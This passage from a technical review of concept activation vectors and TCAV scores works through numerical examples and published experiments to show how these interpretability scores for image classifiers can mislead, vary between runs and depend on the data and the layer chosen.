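When a CAV is trained to separate two concepts, the scores rank the concepts against each other. Swapping the two sets reverses the CAV and flips the sign of every sensitivity, so the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. Suppose that *a*₁ measures stripes, *a*₂ measures dots, and the zebra logit is 2*a*₁ + *a*₂, so both patterns raise the logit. The relative CAV for stripes against dots is (1, −1)/√2, which gives a sensitivity of 0.71 for every photograph. "Striped" therefore scores 1 and "dotted" scores 0, but the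 0 does not mean that adding dots would lower the zebra logit.

### What the count leaves out

Most obviously, the TCAV score leaves out the size of the sensitivities. Using the CAV (0.6, 0.8) again, a network with the zebra logit 3*a*₁ has a sensitivity of 1.8, and one with the logit 0.01*a*₁ has a sensitivity of 0.006. Both get a TCAV score of 1.0, although the effect in the second network is too small to change almost any classification. The significance test, which repeats the calculation with other random images, may not reveal this, since a tiny effect can be perfectly consistent.

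In these two networks, everything after the layer is linear, so the gradient, and therefore the sensitivity, is the same for every input. The score is 1 if the sensitivity is positive and 0 if it is negative. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, note that the gradient is also constant at the last layer before the logits, where only a weighted sum remains. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, saw a related score become more extreme in later layers, which they attribute to the network's remaining layers becoming closer to linear. An increase in the score from layer to layer is therefore weak evidence that the concept matters more to the later layers.

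This makes it hard to interpret a score of 0.5, which Kim and colleagues treat as the score of a concept unrelated to the class. In a linear case, no single CAV can produce that score. If the sensitivity is exactly zero, the score is 0, because the formula counts only positive values. A small error in the CAV makes the sensitivity positive or negative for all inputs at once, so the score becomes 1 or 0. A score of 0.5 can only be an average over many CAVs.

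Scores between 0 and 1 come from nonlinearity in the later layers. Suppose the CAV is (1, 0) and the zebra logit rises with *a*₁ until *a*₁ reaches 3, then falls. If 80 per cent of the zebra photographs have an *a*₁ below 3, the TCAV score is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the slopes were a thousand times gentler, because the score measures the share of photographs on the side where the logit rises, not how important the concept is.

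The score also doesn't depend on whether the concept is present in the inputs. Suppose a network computes its logit for "sofa" as 2*a*₁ + *a*₂, where *a*₁ measures stripes, and every sofa in the probe dataset is plain, so *a*₁ is 0. With the CAV (1, 0), the sensitivity is 2 for every sofa and the TCAV score is 1.0, even though stripes contributed nothing to any of these logits. The score is useful for learning whether stripes *would* affect the network, as a hospital might want to know about ink marks on skin before any appear, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the network recognised these particular sofas.

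Feng and colleagues nonetheless argue that TCAV measures how "necessary" a concept is to a class, which they define as how strongly the concept is present, on average, in the inputs that the network assigns to the class. Their proof covers the average sensitivity instead of the TCAV score, and only at the last layer. They also assume that activations and weights have length one, and that the network assigns an input to the class only when the dot product of its activation and the weights exceeds a threshold. For presence and average sensitivity to agree to within 0.1, the theorem requires a threshold of at least 0.99875, which means every activation in the class must lie within about three degrees of the weights. Presence and sensitivity can hardly differ when the activations are that close to the weights. Without that condition, they can differ as much as they do for the plain sofas.

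### When the classifier points away from the concept

A CAV is the direction a linear classifier learns in order to separate two sets of activations. This can differ from the direction in which an activation moves when the concept appears in a picture. The examples so far have assumed that the two directions are the same.

Let *s* be 1 when a picture has stripes and 0 when it doesn't, and let *d* be a disturbance that has nothing to do with stripes, such as the brightness of the photograph. The first neuron responds to both and the second only to the disturbance:

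*a*₁ = *s* + *d*, *a*₂ = *d*.

When *d* is 0, the striped pictures have activations (1, 0) and the plain ones (0, 0). When *d* is 3, they have (4, 3) and (3, 3). No threshold on *a*₁ separates the two groups, because its values in increasing order, 0, 1, 3 and 4, alternate between plain and striped. Subtracting *a*₂ from *a*₁ removes the disturbance and leaves exactly *s*, so the best separating direction is (1, −1)/√2. A sound engineer can remove traffic noise from a recording in much the same way, by subtracting the signal of a second microphone that picks up only the traffic.

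Now suppose the zebra logit is *a*₂. Adding stripes to a picture changes only *a*₁, so this network does not respond to them. Yet the sensitivity is (0, 1) · (1, −1)/√2 = −0.71 for every photograph. The TCAV score is therefore 0, and a user would conclude that stripes count against "zebra". The second neuron has a weight in the classifier because it helps to cancel the disturbance, and the calculation treats that weight as part of the concept.

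The alternative is to subtract the average activation of the plain pictures from that of the striped ones. If the disturbance is equally common in both sets, it cancels out and the difference is (1, 0). The sensitivity is then zero, which is correct.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, make this the basis of *pattern-based CAVs*. They take the distinction from research on brain imaging, where the weights of a classifier are a *filter* and the trace that a signal leaves in the data is a *pattern*. In terms of regression, a filter predicts the label *t* (concept or no concept) from the activation, while a pattern predicts the activation from the label. Solving the second problem gives

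**p** = cov(**a**, *t*) / var(*t*),

where cov is the covariance and var the variance. When the label has only two values, coded as 0 and 1, this equals the difference of the two means.

Pahde and colleagues prove that, with such a disturbance, the two usual ways of training the classifier, logistic regression and support vector machines, both tend to find a direction that deviates from the concept's. Among directions that keep the two sets equally far apart on average, training favours the one along which the points scatter least. Other noise reduces this deviation. If each neuron in the example also had its own independent noise, with the same variance as *d*, the best direction would be (2, −1)/√5 and the false sensitivity would shrink from −0.71 to −0.45.

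The scale of the neurons causes a similar error. If a neuron's values become ten times larger, so do the concept's effect on that neuron and the corresponding entry in the difference of means. But in logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, the corresponding weight becomes ten times smaller, because a smaller weight achieves the same separation. Rescaling the neurons before training helps, but users often skip it.

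#### Tests on trained networks

Pahde and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept, such as a skin lesion with and without a printed timestamp, and used the difference between the two activations as the true direction. They compared both kinds of CAV in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier, on three datasets. The difference of means was always closer to the true direction. The classifier's direction separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it better, which is what it was trained to do.

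They also drew artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as the wing or the beak, while the other parts varied at random. A network can identify these classes only through the defining part. They measured how far the TCAV score for that part was from 0.5. The difference of means gave the maximum distance in all three networks they tested. Four kinds of linear classifier gave the maximum in ResNet18 but smaller distances in the other two networks.

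The ResNet18 result may have little to do with the quality of the CAVs. After its last block of convolutional layers, a standard ResNet18 only averages the activations and takes a weighted sum, so nearly any direction taken from the block's output would score 0 or 1. The measure also ignores whether a score is above or below 0.5, so a CAV that gives the defining part a score of 0, as though the part counted against its own class, would be rated a complete success.

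Using a CAV to change a network is a harder test. Pahde and colleagues trained VGG16 on pictures of skin lesions, with timestamps on some of the melanomas, which encouraged it to treat the timestamp as a sign of cancer. They then retrained it with a penalty on the square of its sensitivity to the timestamp. They traced predictions back to the pixels to measure the share that came from the timestamp. This share fell from 0.62 to 0.26 when the penalty used the difference of means, but no lower than 0.54 when it used a classifier. In ResNet18, accuracy on pictures that all had a timestamp rose from 0.54 to 0.73 with the difference of means, compared with at most 0.60 with the classifiers. But accuracy on clean pictures fell from 0.84 to 0.76, so the penalty seems to have also removed something useful.

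#### Concepts that occur together

The difference of means works in the disturbance example because *d* is equally common in both sets. Real concepts are rarely so well balanced. Let *a*₁ be 1 when a picture contains dry grass and *a*₂ be 1 when it contains stripes. Grass appears in 80 per cent of the striped pictures and 20 per cent of the reference examples. The means are (0.8, 1) and (0.2, 0), so the difference is (0.6, 1).

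If the zebra logit is *a*₁, the network responds only to grass, but the sensitivity to "striped" is 0.6, or 0.51 once the CAV has length one, and the TCAV score is 1.0. This time the linear classifier does better, because it can separate the two sets by *a*₂ alone, which gives the direction (0, 1) and a sensitivity of zero. With ridge regression, another common way to train the classifier, a strong penalty on large weights turns the direction towards the difference of means, so the sensitivity is no longer zero.

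Neither method therefore works for all purposes, since the classifier is wrong about the disturbance and the difference of means about the grass. The user also cannot tell from the activations whether a difference of means is misleading. The activations could be exactly the same if stripes themselves switched on the first neuron in some pictures, and a sensitivity of 0.6 would then be right. To decide between the two explanations, the user needs different pictures, such as striped objects that are no more likely to stand on grass than the reference examples are, or the same object with and without stripes. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work.

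### Larger steps

Several researchers have kept the CAV and changed the way they measure its effect. Pfau and colleagues replace the derivative with a step of fixed length. Suppose a zebra logit stays flat until *a*₁ reaches 1 and rises after that. A photograph with *a*₁ = 0.5 has a sensitivity of zero to the direction (1, 0), but a step of length 1 would take it past the bend and raise the logit. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), computes

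*s*(*x*) = *p*(**a**(*x*) + α**v**) − *p*(**a**(*x*)),

where *p* is the probability of the class and α the length of the step. In their experiments α was 10. They suggest choosing a length that changes the probabilities by between 0.001 and 0.1.

RCAV measures both the size and the sign of the effect on a single input, but its score for a whole class is just the share of inputs whose probability does not fall, minus 0.5. A tiny increase on every input therefore still gets the highest possible score.

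RCAV also measures a class's probability, whereas TCAV measures its logit, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a step raises the zebra logit by 1 and the horse logit by 2, and leaves the taxi logit unchanged. The probability of "zebra" rises from 0.5 to 0.73 if the network had split its probability equally between zebra and taxi, but falls from 0.5 to 0.27 if the split was between zebra and horse. Pfau and colleagues state that any fixed CAV gets an extreme score when the rest of the network is linear. This is true for logits, and for probabilities when there are only two classes, but with three or more classes the same step can raise a class's probability for some inputs and lower it for others.

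To compare RCAV with TCAV, researchers raised the contrast of cancerous lymph node images in the training data, so that the network could learn contrast as a cue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3 per cent and recorded how much the prediction changed. In an early layer, RCAV correctly ranked pairs of images by their sensitivity to contrast 92 per cent of the time and TCAV 45 per cent, where guessing would give 50. In three later layers, RCAV was right 83 to 91 per cent of the time and TCAV 68 to 70. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, the figures were 64 per cent for RCAV and 53 for TCAV.

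Pfau and colleagues attribute the gap to the non-linearity that a derivative misses. Their test of step lengths casts some doubt on this. With a step a hundred times shorter, RCAV still ordered 81 per cent of the pairs correctly. The average change in probability grew in proportion to the step, from 0.00002 at a length of 0.1 to 0.002 at a length of 10, so the network was close to linear over that range, at least on average. Much of the improvement may instead come from measuring probabilities.

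RCAV uses the same kind of CAV as TCAV, so any error in the CAV's direction also affects RCAV. It also assumes that a concept has the same direction in every picture. Pfau and colleagues checked this by comparing each picture's activations before and after they changed the concept. By their measure, the best single direction reproduced 37 to 84 per cent of the activation changes for contrast, depending on the layer, but only 24 to 44 per cent for textures. They think this explains the weaker results on clothes. A long step may also produce an activation that no real picture produces, where the network's output is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

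### Effects that have already happened

A derivative can also miss a concept that has already had its full effect, a problem called *saturation*. Suppose the zebra logit is 3*a*₁ when *a*₁ is below 1 and stays at 3 above that. In a photograph of a very stripy zebra, with *a*₁ = 2, more stripes wouldn't change the logit, so the sensitivity is zero even though the stripes account for the entire logit. A dataset of such photographs would give "striped" a TCAV score of 0, and a longer step in the concept's direction wouldn't change that.

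Schrouff and colleagues deal with this by comparing each input with a *baseline*, an activation **a**′ that stands for the absence of information, such as that of a black image. Their *integrated conceptual sensitivity* (ICS) follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the sensitivity along the way. It then multiplies this average by the distance that the activation has moved along the CAV:

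ICS(*x*) = [ (**a**(*x*) − **a**′) · **v** ] × [ average of ∇*h* · **v** between **a**′ and **a**(*x*) ].

For the stripy zebra, with a baseline of *a*₁ = 0 and the CAV (1, 0), the sensitivity is 3 over the first half of the path from the baseline and 0 over the second. The average sensitivity is 1.5 and the distance is 2, so the ICS is 1.5 × 2 = 3, which is the full effect of the stripes. Plain sofas would get an ICS of zero for stripes if the baseline were also plain, so the ICS reflects whether the concept is present. For a whole class, Schrouff and colleagues average the ICS values instead of counting signs.

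They tested this on a small network they trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and their colour was unrelated to their orientation. The network classified every test image correctly. Its activations still encoded colour, and TCAV found colour significant in two of the three layers, although the sensitivities were small. Across repeated CAVs, the scores of irrelevant concepts were mostly near 0 or near 1, as expected where the later layers are close to linear. The ICS for colour was close to zero.

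TCAV scores and the ICS also differ on ordinary photographs. For the class "basketball", the ball, jersey, floor and hoop all had a TCAV score of 1, while race had 0.91 and gender 0.85. The ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its values for race and gender were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this does not prove the network unbiased. For "zebra", the ICS of "zigzagged" was also indistinguishable from that of the shuffled CAVs, although its TCAV score of 0.0002 looks like strong evidence that zigzags make the network less likely to predict "zebra".

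The result depends on the baseline. Besides black and white images, Schrouff and colleagues propose an activation for which the network's output is maximally uncertain, and one made by subtracting a multiple of the CAV from the input's activation. With this last baseline, the formula simplifies to *h*(**a**) − *h*(**a** − λ**v**), where λ is the amount subtracted. This removes some of the concept, whereas RCAV adds some. For the stripy zebra, removing 2 units gives the correct answer of 3, but removing half a unit gives zero, because *a*₁ is still above 1.

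With a fixed baseline such as a black image, reversing the CAV does not change the ICS, because the CAV appears twice in the formula. A direction from plain to striped therefore gets the same ICS as the direction from striped to plain. A positive value means that the input's difference from the baseline along this line raised the output. It does not show whether the input has more or less of the concept than the baseline, which requires a separate check.

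The ICS values of several concepts also don't add up to the output. Integrated gradients, the pixel method that ICS adapts, divides the whole change in the output among the pixels, but ICS loses this property when it measures changes only along the CAVs. ICS also depends on the quality of the CAVs. When Schrouff and colleagues cut the concept pictures from 30 per activation value to one per ten values, the gap in ICS between relevant and irrelevant concepts shrank from 45 to 15 per cent. If the CAV for "striped" points partly towards grass, the score still partly reflects grass after averaging along a path.

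### Regions instead of directions

RCAV and ICS both need a single direction for the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give an example in which there may not be one. A network distinguishes zebras, tigers, lions and cows. Suppose their activations form four clusters at the corners of a square:

| Animal | Activation | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (1, 1) | yes |
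| Tiger | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so a linear last layer can classify all four. The network clearly keeps striped and plain animals apart, but no straight line separates the two groups, and a linear classifier can get at most three of the four clusters right. The difference of means gives no direction, because both means are (0, 0).

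Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the straight boundary with one that can curve. They use a *kernel*, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones, to measure how close an activation is to the examples with the concept and to those without it. A support vector classifier built on this kernel divides the space into a region where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent. A new zebra near (1, 1) falls in the striped region because other zebras surround it, no matter how far away the tigers are. With 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it, these classifiers recognised concepts in new inputs much more accurately than linear ones, especially in the later layers.

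A region has no single direction, so there is no CAV to multiply with the gradient. The replacement for the TCAV score, called TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs whose activations lie inside the region. To evaluate it, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the proportion of each class that shows the concept according to human annotators. The correlations were:

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
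|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully, and they give the example of TCAV linking yellow wings to American crows, which are black. But a high correlation with this proportion is what we would expect from an accurate concept detector, and TCAV is not a concept detector. A network might raise its logit for "crow" in response to yellow wings even if it has never seen a yellow-winged crow. The TCAR score does not depend on the layers after the chosen one. Replacing their weights with random numbers would ruin the network's predictions but leave every TCAR score unchanged. A TCAR score therefore shows that information about the concept is available to the later layers, but not whether they use it.

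Sensitivity can also be measured when the boundary is curved. Feng and colleagues mention a later method by Bai and colleagues that replaces the CAV with the gradient of a concept classifier, so the direction can differ between inputs. In the square, the direction towards "striped" from a lion near (1, −1) could then point up to the zebras or left to the tigers, depending on the lion's exact position. But the classifier is still trained to separate pictures with the concept from those without it. Given the neurons *s* + *d* and *d*, a flexible classifier also separates the pictures best by subtracting one from the other, so the network that ignores stripes again appears sensitive to them.

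## How much the score varies between repeated runs

A CAV is an estimate that depends on which reference examples the user draws. In the earlier example, the striped photographs had an average activation of (5, 3) and the random ones (1, 2), so the arrow from the random average to the striped one was (4, 1). Another batch of random photographs might average (1, 3.5), which gives the arrow (4, −0.5). Suppose the zebra logit rises by one for each unit of the second number and ignores the first. The sensitivity for every zebra is then 0.24 with the first batch and −0.12 with the second, so the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0 even though only the random photographs changed.

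*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes a case where a user gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. The first score suggests that the concept makes the class more likely, and the second suggests that it makes no difference.

### The original test

Kim and colleagues point out that any set of pictures produces a CAV, even a random one. As a safeguard, they train the CAV many times, typically 500, and check that the scores are consistent. If *s* runs give scores with mean *m* and standard deviation *d*, the test statistic is

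*t* = (*m* − 0.5) / (*d* / √*s*).

A two-sided t-test turns the scores from repeated runs into a p-value, the probability of a mean at least as far from 0.5 as the observed one, in either direction, if the true mean were 0.5. The paper also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, in this case two, so 0.05 becomes 0.025. That is too lenient for a user who tests 20 concepts at five layers. Even if the test worked perfectly and no concept had any effect, an average of 2.5 of the 100 results would be significant.

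A significant result shows that, for this example set, the average score over many batches of reference examples differs from 0.5. It does not show that the concept's name is right or that the effect is large. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10 runs, *t* is 0.63 and the p-value is 0.54. With 500 runs, *t* is 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.00001. The p-value falls because the mean is measured more precisely, even though it is no further from 0.5.

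The test can also mislead in two ways. If the logit has stopped responding to the layer, every sensitivity is zero and every run gives a score of 0, so the test detects a highly consistent negative influence where there is none. If a concept strongly raises the logit for half of the zebras and strongly lowers it for the other half, every run gives a score near 0.5 and the test detects no influence.

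### Runs that share the same concept pictures

Each run draws new reference examples but keeps the same 30 striped photographs. The runs therefore provide independent evidence about these photographs, but not about stripes in general. If the photographs are unusual, every run has the same error, and adding runs makes the result look more certain without correcting it.

In an extreme case, repeated runs can make a meaningless concept look significant. A user picks 30 random photographs, calls them "striped", and compares them in each run with 30 new random photographs. Both sets come from the same source, so there is no concept to find. If the CAV is the difference of means and the later layers are linear, the sign of the sensitivity depends only on which set has the higher average along the gradient. The "striped" average is the same in every run. If it happens to be one standard error above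 the average for all photographs, it is higher than the reference set's average in 84 per cent of runs. The mean TCAV score is then 0.84, which is highly statistically significant over 500 runs.

If the averages follow a normal distribution, the mean score of a meaningless set is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. At the threshold of 0.025, about 36 per cent of these sets would pass the test with 10 runs, and about 90 per cent with 500. A sound test would pass 2.5 per cent in both cases. Networks whose later layers are less linear should give less extreme scores, but the shared error remains.

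The remedy is to vary the concept pictures too, ideally by collecting several example sets independently. A user can also run the whole procedure on many random sets and count how often their scores are as far from 0.5 as the score for "striped". In the linear case, one random set in 25 would have a mean score below 0.02 or above 0.98, so even a score of 0.98 would be only modest evidence.

Schnoor and colleagues give a formula that shows how much the concept pictures contribute. For a difference of means, the covariance of the CAV (the table of the variances and covariances of its numbers) is

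Cov(**v**) = Σ_ref / *n*_ref + Σ_con / *n*_con,

where Σ_ref and Σ_con are the covariances of the reference and concept activations, and *n*_ref and *n*_con are the numbers of pictures. Suppose each activation has a variance of 1 along some direction, and the user has 30 concept pictures. With 30 reference examples, the CAV's variance along that direction is 0.067. With 300 it is 0.037, and with an unlimited number it is still 0.033. Reference examples are cheap, but they can remove only half of the original variance.

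Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments are consistent with this. When they used more concept examples, the CAV and the sensitivities became more stable in all four types of data they tried, while the stability of the TCAV score improved less predictably. They add that a larger example set may still represent the concept badly.

### More reference examples

In their main analysis, Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept examples fixed and increase *N*, the number of reference examples in each run. They measure a CAV's variability as the sum of its components' variances. For the difference of means, doubling *N* halves this total variance, because the average of *N* independent activations has a variance proportional to 1/*N* and nothing else in the CAV varies.

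For logistic regression, they prove that the CAV's errors approach a normal distribution whose variance also falls as 1/*N*. The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The reference activations lie on every side of the average concept activation.
- The classifier's constant *b* falls as the reference examples come to outnumber the concept examples, in such a way that *N*e^*b* settles at a fixed value.
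- The classifier's weights settle at fixed values.
- Very large activations are rare enough.

Wenkmann and Garreau call the third assumption the central one. Under this assumption, the theorem shows how fast the CAV settles, given that it does. Deriving the variance from the distribution also requires a technical condition that prevents rare, huge errors from dominating the average. The sensitivity for a fixed input is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance falls at the same rate as the CAV's.

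They tested this on photographs, a table of census data for predicting income, film reviews, and models that combine images and text. For each value of *N* from 10 to 300, they computed 50 CAVs, and they repeated the experiment ten times. They report that the variance fell roughly as 1/*N* throughout, which from 10 to 300 would be a thirtyfold reduction. The curves they fitted to one layer of ResNet-50 vary more than this suggests:

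| Method for finding the CAV | Variance at *N* = 10 | Variance at *N* = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

The original TCAV software uses a support vector machine by default, so many users may gain little from adding more reference examples. The remaining variance may come from randomness in the training procedure, or the theory may hold only for samples larger than 300.

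#### Why the score can stay unstable

A more stable CAV does not guarantee a more stable TCAV score, because the score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity. Suppose a zebra photograph would have a sensitivity of exactly zero if the CAV were computed from unlimited reference examples. With a limited number, error in the CAV makes the sensitivity slightly positive or slightly negative. Adding examples reduces the error, but the sign still comes out positive about half the time.

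All the photographs share one CAV, so their sensitivities can change sign together between runs. When the later layers are linear, either all of them change sign or none do. Sign changes in the same direction add up in the score, whereas independent changes among many sensitivities close to zero would mostly cancel out.

Wenkmann and Garreau support this account with intuition and experiments but do not prove it. Strictly, only a sensitivity of exactly zero keeps an unstable sign however many reference examples the user adds. A photograph with a sensitivity slightly above zero eventually gets a reliable sign, though this may take an impractical number of examples.

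They report that the variance of the score stayed about the same in most settings. In their fitted curves for ResNet-50 with logistic regression, however, it fell between *N* = 10 and *N* = 300, from 0.0053 to 0.0015 in one layer and from 0.0084 to 0.0008 in another. The standard deviation at *N* = 300 was only 0.03 to 0.04. The score for "female" in the first layer of the income model was much less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.27 at *N* = 300 when they used a support vector machine. But the CAV's own variance had hardly fallen there either, so the instability need not come from photographs or people with sensitivity near zero.

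For a stable CAV, which someone might need to change a network's behaviour, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many reference examples as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the reference examples into several batches, computing a score from each and averaging the scores. The variance of an average of *s* independent scores is 1/*s* times that of a single score. In an experiment with 2,000 reference images, the variance fell as the number of batches grew. Doubling the number of batches took about 1.5 times as long. The right numbers differ between networks, layers and classifiers, so they recommend working them out again for each.

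### Calculating the uncertainty of a concept

Researchers can also calculate the uncertainty directly instead of repeating the analysis. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) proposed an early method for this, U-ACE, in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, having found that repeated random sampling measured the uncertainty of concept scores poorly. They distinguish two sources of uncertainty. A concept may be missing from the probe dataset, or it may be hard to recognise in the network's activations because it is ambiguous or irrelevant to the task.

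U-ACE uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture, so the user can define a concept with a word such as "striped". For each concept, the method looks for the direction in the network's activations that best reproduces CLIP's scores across the probe dataset. An angle *a* measures the mismatch, from 0° for a perfect fit to 90° for none. If θ is the angle between CLIP's representations of a picture and of the word, the method estimates the amount of the concept in that picture as

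cos θ cos *a*, with an error of sin θ sin *a*.

For a picture with θ = 60°, a perfect fit gives 0.5 with no error, while a mismatch of 60° gives 0.25 with an error of 0.75.

The method then predicts the network's logit from a weighted sum of the concept amounts and uses the weights as importance scores. It is Bayesian, so it starts with a distribution of plausible weights and updates it with the data. This starting distribution is concentrated more closely around zero for concepts with a larger average error.

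Random variation in scores matters most when the list of concepts is long. Suppose one relevant concept has a true score of 1, and the irrelevant ones get independent, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Each irrelevant concept then has a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring above 1. The relevant concept ranks first 79 per cent of the time with 10 irrelevant concepts, but only 10 per cent of the time with 100. Piratla and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary linear regression, and show that under the same simplified assumptions U-ACE gives the irrelevant concepts a score of zero.

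The drawback is that a score near zero may mean either that the concept is unimportant or that the data contain little information about it. The spread that the method calculates around the weight doesn't show which is true, because the starting distribution makes the spread narrower for the concepts with the largest errors.

### Replacing votes with probabilities

Schnoor and colleagues build the uncertainty into the TCAV score itself. In the original score, each photograph casts a vote of 1 or 0. Their α-TCAV replaces this vote with

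Φ(α*S*),

where *S* is the sensitivity and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below *z*. A sensitivity far above zero still counts as nearly 1, and one far below zero as nearly 0. A sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5. The number α sets how steep the change is. As α grows, the smooth vote approaches the original one, and as α approaches zero, every vote approaches 0.5.

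The choice of α assumes that the sensitivity of one photograph is normally distributed over repeated draws of the CAV, with mean μ and variance σ²/*N*, where μ is the sensitivity without sampling error and *N* is the total number of pictures used for the CAV. Suppose μ = 0.04, σ = 1 and *N* = 100. The standard deviation is then 1/√100 = 0.1, so the mean is 0.4 standard deviations above zero. The chance of a positive vote is Φ(0.4) ≈ 0.655, and the variance of the vote is 0.655 × 0.345 ≈ 0.23.

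If the user instead divides the 100 pictures into five batches of 20, each batch gives a noisier CAV. The standard deviation rises to 1/√20 = 0.22, and the chance of a positive vote falls to Φ(0.18) = 0.57. The average of the five votes has a variance of 0.57 × 0.43 / 5, or about 0.05. Splitting the pictures makes the result much more stable but moves it towards 0.5.

Schnoor and colleagues propose two settings for α. The first, α* = √(*N*/(*s* − 1))/σ, gives the same mean as averaging over *s* batches. The second, α† = √*N*/σ, makes the vote equal to the probability that μ is positive, given the observed sensitivity and no prior preference for any value of μ. In the example, α* is 5 and α† is 10. An observed sensitivity of 0.05 counts as 1 in the original score, 0.60 with α* and 0.69 with α†.

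Since μ is positive, the correct vote is 1. The last column gives the average squared distance from it:

| Method | Mean | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote from 100 pictures | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Average of five votes from 20 pictures each | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Smooth vote with α* | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Smooth vote with α† | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Always answering 0.5 would give a squared error of 0.25. With such a weak signal, averaging and smoothing do little better, and most of their advantage over the single vote comes from giving answers closer to 0.5.

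A whole class needs more than one value of σ, because photographs with different gradients have different sampling errors. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity by its own standard deviation, calculated from the CAV's covariance, before smoothing and averaging. They prove that if the sampling errors are normal and the covariance is known, the version with α* has the same mean as averaging over batches and no larger variance. In practice the user has to estimate the covariance, so the guarantee may not hold exactly.

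They therefore recommend computing one CAV from all the pictures instead of splitting them. This conflicts with Wenkmann and Garreau's advice only if the user can choose the smooth score. For the original score, splitting can still make the result more stable.

#### A test on pictures of birds

Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on ten attributes and ten species from a standard collection of bird photographs. They computed CAVs from 40, 160 or 400 pictures and repeated the random draw of pictures 250 times for each setting. The original score varied most. The version with α* closely matched the average over five batches and had a lower variance. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so users who only want to know which concepts rank highest may gain little from it.

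Checking the probabilities required a correct sign for each sensitivity, which came from a benchmark CAV computed on separate pictures. The check left out photographs whose benchmark sensitivity was too close to zero to have a clear sign. This makes the check easier, because the votes of those photographs are the least stable.

One benchmark compared all birds that had an attribute with all birds that lacked it. The other made the comparison within each species and then averaged over species. The difference matters if, for example, most of the birds with yellow wings are goldfinches, because the first benchmark would then point partly towards goldfinches. The setting α† gave the most accurate probabilities on the first benchmark, but α* was generally more reliable on the second. With more pictures, some of the smoothed class scores moved further from the second benchmark, because the sampling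 error had shrunk and the difference between the two directions was more visible.

#### What the probability refers to

With α†, a vote of 0.95 means a 95 per cent probability that the sensitivity to the average CAV is positive, if the model's assumptions hold. This is not the probability that the network relies on the concept.

The probability concerns only the sign of the sensitivity. With μ = 0.04 and 10,000 pictures, the mean is four standard deviations above zero, so the probability will almost always be close to 1, even though the effect on the logit is as small as it was with 100 pictures. The calculation also ignores the possibility that μ is exactly zero. If it is, the probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one neutral concept in ten scores above 0.9 for a given photograph. Averaging over the class may not help, because all the photographs share the same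 CAV.

The average CAV may also point towards something other than the concept. In the earlier dry-grass example, the difference of means made a network that ignores stripes look sensitive to them. More photographs of the same kind would only bring the probability of a positive sensitivity closer to 1. Schnoor and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing cannot correct this error, and that agreement with a benchmark CAV does not show that the concept has a causal effect.

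## How the score depends on the data and the layer

Averaging the score over many batches of reference examples, as Wenkmann and Garreau recommend, doesn't help if every batch comes from the same unusual collection, or if the score would be different at another layer. Researchers have measured these effects by keeping a network fixed and varying the user's choices of data and layer.

### One network, two datasets

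In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two collections of photographs to explain the same network, a ResNet18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. The collections, ADE20k (19,733 photographs) and Pascal (10,103), both belong to Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

The simplest of the three methods they tried was a surrogate, a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the human labels for each photograph. For four of the scenes, these concepts had the largest weights:

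| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The network was the same both times, so the differences come from the photographs and their labels. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of the Pascal photographs and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k ones. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

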